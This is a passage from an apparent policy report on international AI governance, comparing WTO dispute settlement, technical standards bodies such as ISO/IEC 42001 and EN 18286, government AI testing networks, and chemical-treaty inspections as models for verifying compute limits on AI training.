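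The United States was complaining about the WTO's Appellate Body well before Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists complaints that judges missed deadlines, finished cases after their terms had ended, and reopened panels' findings of fact. The more serious complaint is that the judges invented obligations that no government had accepted. Someone who shares Thiel's worry about institutions that grow could take this seriously. But what happened next counts against that worry as much as the complaint supports it, because the United States was able to shut down the Appellate Body on its own, without leaving the WTO or winning a vote.

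A government that loses a WTO dispute can still appeal, even though the Appellate Body has no members to hear the case. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The ruling cannot be adopted while the appeal is pending, so the winner can never ask to retaliate. The United States did this in February 2026 after a panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, its main climate law. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed on the same day that it again refused to fill the vacancies. The WTO's legal director put the number of such appeals at 25, according to *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026), though other counts are higher.

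Governments bring fewer cases to the WTO than they used to. They brought nearly 600 in its first 25 years, or about 24 a year. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis, which is about eight a year over almost seven years. A shortage of trade disputes probably doesn't explain the fall. Still, members continue to settle cases, and some losers choose not to appeal. The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system no longer functions.

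Some WTO members have built a partial replacement for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They agree to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. With Cambodia's entry in September 2026, the arrangement has 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. They include the European Union, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil, but not the United States or India. The arbitrators had decided only two appeals by March 2026, but Okonjo-Iweala argues in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* that the better measure is how many members have given up the option of blocking a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. In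 their first case, about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, the arbitrators deferred more to national authorities than the Appellate Body had, as IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes. This partly meets one American objection, but has had no visible effect on the US position so far.

In 2022, WTO members set a 2024 deadline for repairing the whole dispute settlement system, but they missed it. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), kept by two long-time WTO observers, records no movement on dispute settlement since December 2024.

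### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Trump announced a 10% tariff on all imports and higher rates for 60 countries. Such tariffs break the promised tariff ceilings and the most-favoured-nation rule unless an exception covers them. China, Canada and Brazil opened WTO cases against American tariffs that year. These had little practical effect, since the United States could block any ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, as it did in 2020 after a panel ruled against Trump's earlier tariffs on China. More than 20 trading partners made concessions or struck deals with Washington instead, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026).

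The US Supreme Court stopped the tariffs in February 2026, when it held that the emergency law Trump had used did not give him the power to impose them. He replaced them with a temporary levy under another law, and as that ran out in July he imposed new double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries, as WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reports. Their legal ground was that the countries tolerated imports made with forced labour.

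On 25 November 2026 the Trump administration proposed another set of tariffs, this time on 14 economies which it says produce more than the market demands. The main rates range from 15% for the European Union, Japan and others to 35% for Vietnam, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Hearings begin on 25 January 2027, so the rates may still change. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) cites an estimate that the new round would raise the average American tariff from 12% to above 14%, about where it stood before the Supreme Court intervened. The estimate comes with a count of more than 50 changes to American tariffs since Trump returned to office.

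China's treatment shows that bargaining power can still protect a country when the rules don't. In 2025 China answered American tariffs with its own, without waiting for permission, and restricted exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. The two governments then agreed a truce. The proposed American tariff on Chinese goods is 20%, though American officials wrote that it should be closer to 40% if negotiations were not under way. Vietnam has less to bargain with because it sells a great deal to the United States and buys little from it. It could get its rate down to 20% only by signing a trade agreement.

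All this is a kind of reciprocity, but no impartial body rules on who broke the rules or limits the response. Most other members still apply WTO tariffs to one another, which suggests that the rules constrain governments to some extent even without a court.

### Consensus and the Yaoundé conference

The WTO makes nearly all its decisions by consensus, so any of its 166 members can block one. Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026, with modest hopes of agreeing on a reform plan. They also had to renew a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as films and software, that had been in place since 1998. The United States wanted the ban to be permanent but seemed ready to accept about five years. According to diplomats cited in Africanews' *WTO talks in Yaounde end in deadlock over e-commerce customs duties* (2026), Brazil would not go beyond two years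 and blocked the text to protest the lack of progress on agriculture. The ban lapsed, and the ministers did not adopt the reform plan.

Ministers did adopt minor decisions on small economies and on help for poorer members, and agreed to keep talking about fisheries subsidies, according to WAM's *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues* (2026). The chair attributed the limited results to a lack of time. Six months later, Cameroon gave a franker explanation, quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), that at each of the last four conferences most ministers had gone home after about two days, before decision-making began.

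Governments that wanted to ban duties on e-commerce made agreements among themselves. In May the United States, Japan, South Korea and more than a dozen others agreed not to impose them, as Business Standard's *US and 18 WTO members reach consensus on not imposing ecom duties* (2026) reports. By then 60 members, a partly different group, had accepted a broader e-commerce agreement that included a permanent ban. The full membership has made no further progress. Its General Council met in October and decided nothing, according to McLoone (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, and the next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) describes the reform talks as "treading water".

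Consensus makes governments willing to sign stricter rules, because they know that others cannot later outvote them. Small states value this veto more than most. Greenspon treats the choice between a wide membership and deep, well-kept commitments as a basic trade-off in designing rules for AI. The WTO has a wide membership and fairly deep commitments, but governments agreed to those commitments in 1994 as a single package they had to accept whole, and they have rarely managed to update them since.

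### When a government pleads national security

GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades governments avoided testing what this meant. A state that alone decides whether the exception applies can use it to excuse anything, but judges who make that decision may end up telling a government how to defend itself.

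Ukraine tested the WTO's security exception when it complained that Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods by road and rail through Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia replied that it was protecting its security and that the panel had no right to review that claim. The United States supported this argument, but the panel rejected it in April 2019. The panel decided for itself, as a question of fact, whether an emergency existed. The state could then judge what its essential interests were and what it needed to do to protect them, provided it acted in good faith and the measure had some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia still won the case, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were plainly an emergency. Neither side appealed.

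The United States lost under a similar test. In 2018 Trump put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, including metal from close allies, arguing that America needed its own industry for defence. In December 2022 panels ruling on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found no emergency in international relations that would justify the tariffs, and said a worldwide surplus of steel did not count as one. The Biden administration said it would not let the WTO decide what American security required, and in January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. Trump has since doubled the steel tariff to 50%.

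The rule from the Russian case is sensible, but a powerful government has refused to be bound by it. That refusal matters for AI because governments on both sides of the Pacific already describe AI as a matter of national security. China filed a WTO complaint against American limits on chip exports in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to resolve such issues.

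### What an AI agreement could borrow

The less famous parts of the WTO have lasted best. Members must tell one another about draft product rules that might affect trade and normally give others 60 days to comment. They now send more than 4,000 such notices a year. Most objections are settled in committee, where members raise questions and the government proposing the rule amends it. Members also review one another's trade policies in public, with the largest traders reviewed every three years. Governments could treat planned AI safety rules, and perhaps planned training runs above an agreed size, in much the same way. They should expect gaps, however, because governments are less ready to report what reflects badly on them. WTO members report their subsidies late or not at all so often that 57 of them were backing a proposal on better notification in 2022.

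Impartial rulings would also be useful because the United States and China will disagree about whether a data centre or a safety test complies with an AI agreement. The WTO's experience suggests keeping two protections that worked: a neutral official picks panellists when the parties can't agree, and rulings stand unless everyone objects. The appointment of judges needs the same protection. If sitting judges had stayed on until members agreed on successors, the United States could not have emptied the Appellate Body by blocking appointments, though it could still have ignored the rulings. A security exception would need narrow drafting, along the lines of the ruling in the Russian case, or governments could use it to avoid their obligations.

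Measured retaliation suits rivals because each side knows roughly what a violation will cost, and a dispute over one promise need not destroy the rest. But retaliation is based on the trade the winning country is currently losing, which assumes that the harm can be measured in money and can stop when the violation stops. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth $100 million a year to the country that imposes it, and retaliation would cost that country $120 million a year but starts only after three years. The government can keep a $300 million gain by removing the tariff when retaliation begins. Trade law tolerates this because buyers and sellers mostly find one another again, although foreign firms lose sales and sometimes close. The occasional profitable breach also lets governments under political pressure stay in the system instead of leaving it.

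Some disputes over AI would be of this kind, such as one over a country that refuses to recognise foreign safety certificates in order to favour its own developers. A WTO-style process would handle these well enough, but it would do little about a state that secretly trained a forbidden system. The training might take months, while even the quickest WTO case takes more than a year. If someone then published the model weights or lost control of the system, higher tariffs on that state's exports would not undo it, and arbitrators could not sensibly calculate a level of trade retaliation equivalent to a catastrophe. As with the permanent lead described earlier, only detecting the project and responding before it finished would help, and the WTO has no inspectors and acts too slowly to do this.

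## How do technical standards bodies coordinate, and what have they done for AI?

Trade rules limit how a government may treat foreign goods, but they don't set out what makes a boiler safe or how two computers exchange messages. Engineers do most of that work in standards bodies, which cannot impose fines or inspect factories without permission. The main international bodies, which differ most in who makes their decisions, are ISO, its electrical counterpart the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

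| Body | Who decides | What counts as agreement | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one vote per country | Two-thirds of the committee's participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | About three years |
| ITU | Governments, though companies help with the drafting | No state opposed, if the standard affects policy; ordinary technical ones usually pass after a four-week comment period | A year or more of drafting, then a few months |
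| IEEE | Engineers or companies that join the ballot | At least 75% of the ballot group votes, and 75% of those approve | Up to four years |
| IETF | Anyone who takes part | "Rough consensus", as judged by the working group's chairs, then a steering group's approval | Often two to four years |

At ISO, a national institute or an existing committee proposes a new standard. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote in the committee must approve the proposal, and at least four or five must promise experts for the work. The experts' employers, often companies, usually pay for their time. Once the committee reaches consensus on a draft, the national institutes have 12 weeks to vote on it. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important interest. One objecting country therefore cannot block a standard the way it could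 block a decision at the WTO.

The IETF does not hold formal votes. Its chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion without a count. An unanswered technical objection can hold up a draft however many people support it, but the group can proceed once it has considered and rejected the objection. This process can be slow. The current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic took four years and 28 drafts.

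These bodies can make compatibility standards work without inspectors because of the coordination game described earlier, but safety standards often need more help.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A voluntary standard becomes hard to ignore when somebody a company depends on insists on it. A carmaker can write a quality standard into its contracts, so a supplier who drops the standard loses the customer. An insurer can refuse to cover companies that don't meet a standard. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them. Governments can also insist on standards for what they buy, and a 1996 American law tells federal agencies to use voluntary standards where practical in both purchasing and regulation.

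Legislators can also make a standard compulsory. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that many states then adopted as law. The European Union generally keeps standards voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow one must show in some other way that its product meets the law.

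International standards also spread through world trade law. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a government that regulates a product to base its rules on the relevant international standard, if there is one. The government may depart from the standard only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health.

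Peru used this article against the European Union. An EU regulation of 1989 allowed shops to sell preserved fish as "sardines" only if it was *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European and North African waters. Peru cans a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies, let sellers call the Peruvian fish sardines if the label added a country, region or species. The EU replied that most European consumers took "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*.

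In September 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, holding that a regulation cannot be based on a standard that it contradicts. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to protect consumers, and the judges found that it had. They also held that the standard counted whether or not Codex members had adopted it by consensus. Codex could not enforce the standard itself, but the ruling led the EU to change its regulation in 2003 so that Peruvian fish could be sold as sardines if the label gave the scientific name.

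An international AI standard could gain force in the same way, but Article 2.4 has gaps. It does not require governments to regulate AI. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members, so a test written by a closed group of allies might not qualify. The agreement covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is arguably a service, for which the corresponding WTO rule is weaker. A government that loses such a case today can also leave it unresolved by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges.

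### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42, which first met in Beijing in 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organisation controls how it builds or uses AI.

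To meet the standard, an organisation decides which of its activities its management system will cover, and its top managers adopt an AI policy and say who is responsible for what. Staff then assess the risks, choose how to treat them, and consider how the AI might affect individuals and society. They compare their safeguards with a list of 38 in an annex and justify any they leave out. The organisation must then monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. If it wants a certificate, outside auditors check all this, usually every three years, with a shorter visit each year in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

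The certificate covers how the organisation is managed. The standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities or require a model to pass any particular test, and each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could decide to accept a 5% chance of its model helping someone make a nerve agent, record the decision, put a manager in charge and review the matter every year. An auditor might find the reasoning weak, but the developer would not have exceeded any numerical limit in the standard. The certificate may also exclude the riskiest work, because a company could certify its customer service products and leave out its research laboratory.

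The certificate still has some value, because a developer that keeps good records of its risk decisions is easier to investigate later, much as a chemical plant with good production records is easier to inspect. But it does not prove to a buyer that the model is safe.

### Europe's first standard for the AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal consequences. Its AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but states them in general terms. The details come from harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the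 standard complies with the part of the law that the standard covers.

EN 18286, which specifies a quality management system for companies that supply high-risk AI, is the only AI standard known to have completed this process. The 2026 dates below come from iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert, two websites that track standards and regulation.

| Date | Step |
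|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the coming AI Act |
| Late 2025 | The draft goes out to national members and other interested groups for comment |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal approval vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | A Commission decision gives it legal effect |

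The process took nearly three and a half years from the first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to support other articles. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 mostly concerns how a company runs itself.

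All of the standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international standards did not cover.

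In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up standards development. If the comment stage went well, they would skip the formal vote and address the comments in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exception as temporary. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 apparently did not use the exception, since the record shows a formal vote.

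The delay then changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, cites late standards as one reason companies were finding the Act harder to comply with than expected. It postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028. These dates are fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses, so companies should not count on another postponement if the remaining standards are late. This shows an obvious drawback of relying on voluntary experts to fill in a law, since their delays led legislators to postpone the duties.

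These standards are also not aimed mainly at advanced AI. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for these models (European Commission, *General FAQ*), and developers can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

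### Shared tests from government institutes

Work on testing frontier models has moved fastest in a network of government AI institutes that was founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. Originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

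Members of the network have tested models together to see where their testing methods differ. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise that examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Another exercise, described by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. The published accounts of both exercises name the same nine participants. The United States is not among them, though it hosted a meeting of the network in San Diego in December 2025.

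In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It covers tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions, and sets out the steps in order. The evaluator states why the test is necessary, defines exactly what ability it should measure, and checks that the questions measure that ability. A model's score could be too high if it saw the questions in training, and the test no longer separates the best models if they all score near the top.

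The guide's most useful advice is about how to get a model to show what it can do. It recommends always marking answers in the same way but letting evaluators vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. Suppose an international agreement restricts any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous chemistry. One laboratory tests a model with plain prompts and gets 35%. Another spends a week improving the prompts and gets 60% from the same model. Both have tested it honestly, but they disagree about whether the restriction applies. Governments would have to agree on how hard an evaluator must try before they could rely on the 50% threshold.

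The guide leaves out much of what such an agreement would need. It does not cover deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, most questions specific to agents, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps someone do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. The network may cover some of these later. The guide builds on another guide, NIST AI 800-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released as a draft for public comment in early 2026. The network was still citing it as a draft in July.

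As of late 2026, organizations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 has legal effect in the EU, and the network's guide is non-binding advice. None of the three sets a level of danger above which a developer must not train or release a model.

### Can standards keep up with AI?

AI evaluators still disagree about method. The boiler engineers had decades of explosions to learn from and could measure pressure with a gauge, and chemical inspectors can send a sample to two laboratories and expect both to find the same molecule. NIST (2026) called the result of the San Diego meeting a "preliminary consensus", and the network's guide leaves open whether using versions of a test that need less compute is good practice. The guide also warns that automation may push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy to mark by machine, which may not be the dangerous ones.

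A standard written too early could do harm. If a committee took three years to agree on a test, the best models might all pass it before it was published, and developers could keep advertising the result. Standards bodies can reduce this risk by fixing the testing method and leaving the questions to a body that keeps them private and replaces them often. Someone would have to guard the questions and decide who may use them, which is closer to running an inspectorate than to publishing a standard.

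### Who writes the rules?

Experts from large companies can dominate the drafting of standards because few others can afford years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. By the group's count in an earlier report, more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. When the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials replied that they held no documents showing this information.

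The complaint has legal weight because the EU's highest court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in James Elliott Construction (2016), and people can normally find out who wrote the laws they must follow. The Commission answered that standardisation is a private activity, and that it checks the results before giving them legal effect. Seven of its officials observe the AI committee but do not write the drafts, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then in preparation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency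 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Company influence over standards is a worse problem for AI safety thresholds than for plugs. Competing manufacturers and their customers all want a plug that works. Frontier AI developers also compete, but they all gain from a safety test that their existing models already pass.

Governments also use standards to favour their own industries. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own encryption standard, WAPI. The United States objected, and China shelved the requirement in 2004. In 2006 the members of ISO and IEC rejected WAPI as an international standard and adopted the IEEE's rival design. Governments also compete to lead standards bodies, and in 2022 an American defeated a Russian by 139 votes to 25 to become head of the ITU. Even allies working together on AI tests compete in this way. The American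 institute in the network has said it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

WAPI is still a fairly encouraging case, because the two largest economies disagreed over a standard with security implications and the dispute ended in negotiation and a vote. But China lost only some royalties and prestige in that vote, and a country might expect to lose much more by accepting a limit on advanced AI.

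### When following the standard costs money

A phone maker has to follow the network's standard or its phones cannot make calls, but an AI developer that skips a safety test gets the same model sooner and more cheaply. Greenspon points out that private firms want to build better AI faster than their rivals and that making it safe is costly. He adds that companies writing guidelines for themselves have a clear conflict of interest.

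Customers can put some pressure on developers to meet safety standards, since a bank, for example, does not want a model that leaks its clients' data. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. Insurers can price leaks and faulty advice, but a company that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so it has little reason to buy enough cover. Making every developer bear the cost of a safety rule would take a law, or an agreement between governments if developers could avoid the law by moving abroad.

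People who favour standards can accept all of this and still argue that a regulator or a treaty needs them. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A regulator applying that threshold has to know whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data or compute used in failed runs. If two governments under a treaty counted differently, they could accuse each other of cheating when neither had. A common counting rule would remove that dispute. Like a compatibility standard, it would also be fairly easy to keep, although a developer just above the threshold would lobby for a narrower count. The rule would not make it any easier to stay below an agreed limit.

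I think the strongest case for standards is that they let states agree on methods before a dispute begins, and the chemical treaty supports it. When two laboratories separately found tear gas in samples from Ukraine, the result carried weight because states had already approved the laboratories and the OPCW's procedures. If states had tried to agree on a method after the accusation, Russia would have had good reason to object to any that seemed likely to incriminate it.

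AI standards would need the same head start, as well as China's participation. The government institutes have access to people who test frontier models and produced their first guide within two years, but they have no Chinese member. ISO and IEC are slower, but both countries vote there. Some scholars want to give the IEC a stronger role in AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A practical division of labour would have the institutes develop a test, use it for a while, and then submit the method to SC 42. Chinese experts could challenge it there before any government's compliance depended on the result.

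## Could inspections like those for chemicals verify limits on AI?

Governments can agree on how to count the FLOP in a training run, but someone still has to check that developers count honestly. Inspectors could probably do this for large data centres within a few years, and some of the methods are similar to those used in chemical inspections. They would have much more trouble with small hidden clusters of chips and with AI systems that are already trained.

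In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues looked for lessons in five security agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. They found that inspection powers were vital to the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that the lack of them undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect any AI agreement to need verification, which means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party is keeping its promises. Compute is the easiest thing for an AI inspector to check, because officials can measure it and only a few companies have much of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

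Each part of the chemical system has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Chemical treaty | AI counterpart | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules and quantity thresholds | Chip types and FLOP thresholds | Exists; EU law already uses a FLOP threshold |
| Plant declarations | Registers of chips, data centres and large training runs | Only proposed internationally, but needs no new technology |
| Routine visits | Counting chips and installing cameras | Technique exists; no treaty provides for it |
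| Sampling | Recording a data centre's traffic and rerunning parts of its work | Engineers are building and testing components |
| Managed access | Sealed checking rooms that release only a short result | Engineers are designing them; some of the mathematics is immature |
| Challenge inspections | Short-notice visits to suspected data centres | Only proposed |
| Supervised destruction | Destroying chips in front of inspectors | Only proposed, but simple; no equivalent for copied model weights |

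### What would replace the schedules?

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so an AI treaty cannot easily ban systems by purpose, the way the chemical treaty bans weapons. Most proposals therefore use the size of the training run as a stand-in for danger.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at MIRI, published a similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their book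 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and do not restrict those below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between these thresholds, a developer must report the run in advance and let inspectors monitor it. In the annotated version, the developer hands over its training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives staff of a new international agency supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the developer can start. The agency can ask for saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

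The upper limit is low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This leaves a margin in case better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous. A waterworks may keep a tonne of chlorine because its purpose is peaceful, but a peaceful purpose would not be enough to permit a training run above the limit. The agency's council would have to approve an exception by a two-thirds vote, such as one for medical technology or self-driving cars.

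The agency would have the same three organs as the OPCW.

### How long does a banned training run take?

An AI chip of the H100 class can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run uses 40% of that speed. One chip then does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day,

and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 29,000 chip-days. The time depends on how many chips share the work:

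| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that such a cluster would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is shorter than the five years in the table because it assumes 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which the chips run about twice as fast.

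Inspections like those for chemicals would be too slow for large data centres. A state could have five days before it had to admit challenge inspectors to an undeclared site, and in that time about 5,800 chips could finish a training run of 10^24 operations. Routine visits once or twice a year would miss almost everything, so the draft treaty calls for continuous monitoring. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a better precedent for this. Wasil and colleagues describe how its inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

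These figures assume that a given ability always takes the same amount of compute, but better algorithms keep reducing it. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, which they take from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The rate is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the hundredfold fall would take 2.8 to 7.8 years. Their data end in 2023, and progress may have sped up or slowed since. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, an illustrative rate slightly faster than their interval allows, the hundredfold fall would take 2.6 years.

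Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Another hundredfold fall would reduce the compute needed for the same ability to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can do in 18 days. Reaching that point would take 8.4 years in total at the threefold rate, or 5.1 at the sixfold rate. A cluster too small for the treaty to monitor could then reproduce abilities that now require a large data centre.

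A treaty would therefore have to lower its thresholds much faster than the chemical treaty changes its lists. Adding the Novichok agents took 27 months from the Salisbury attack. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall about twelvefold in that time. In the annotated draft, the agency's Director-General can change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

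*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to choose the new limit. It proposes a "Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and chip buyers partly inspired by the chemical treaty. A panel of experts would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. This seems sensible, but it depends on the same disputed testing methods as the AI standards, and the panel would only learn of a better algorithm after somebody had used it.

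MIRI would try to stop the improvement itself. Its draft restricts research that makes training more efficient, including ways to train on scattered or consumer hardware. Inspectors would interview researchers and could work inside some organisations. Chemical inspection is a poor precedent for this, since the OPCW doesn't try to stop chemists from finding cheaper ways to make solvents. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make the restrictions easier to enforce. But according to the notes to the annotated draft, a few researchers with ordinary computers could still work on a new approach without attracting attention.

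### Finding the chips

Under the annotated draft, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities and register it. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

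Chips are easier to declare than chemicals in one respect, because inspectors can identify individual chips, whereas one batch of thiodiglycol looks much like another. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

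Undeclared chips are a harder problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups by what the inspected state must allow. Satellites and other intelligence need no permission, inspections need access, and some methods need an agreement about the hardware.

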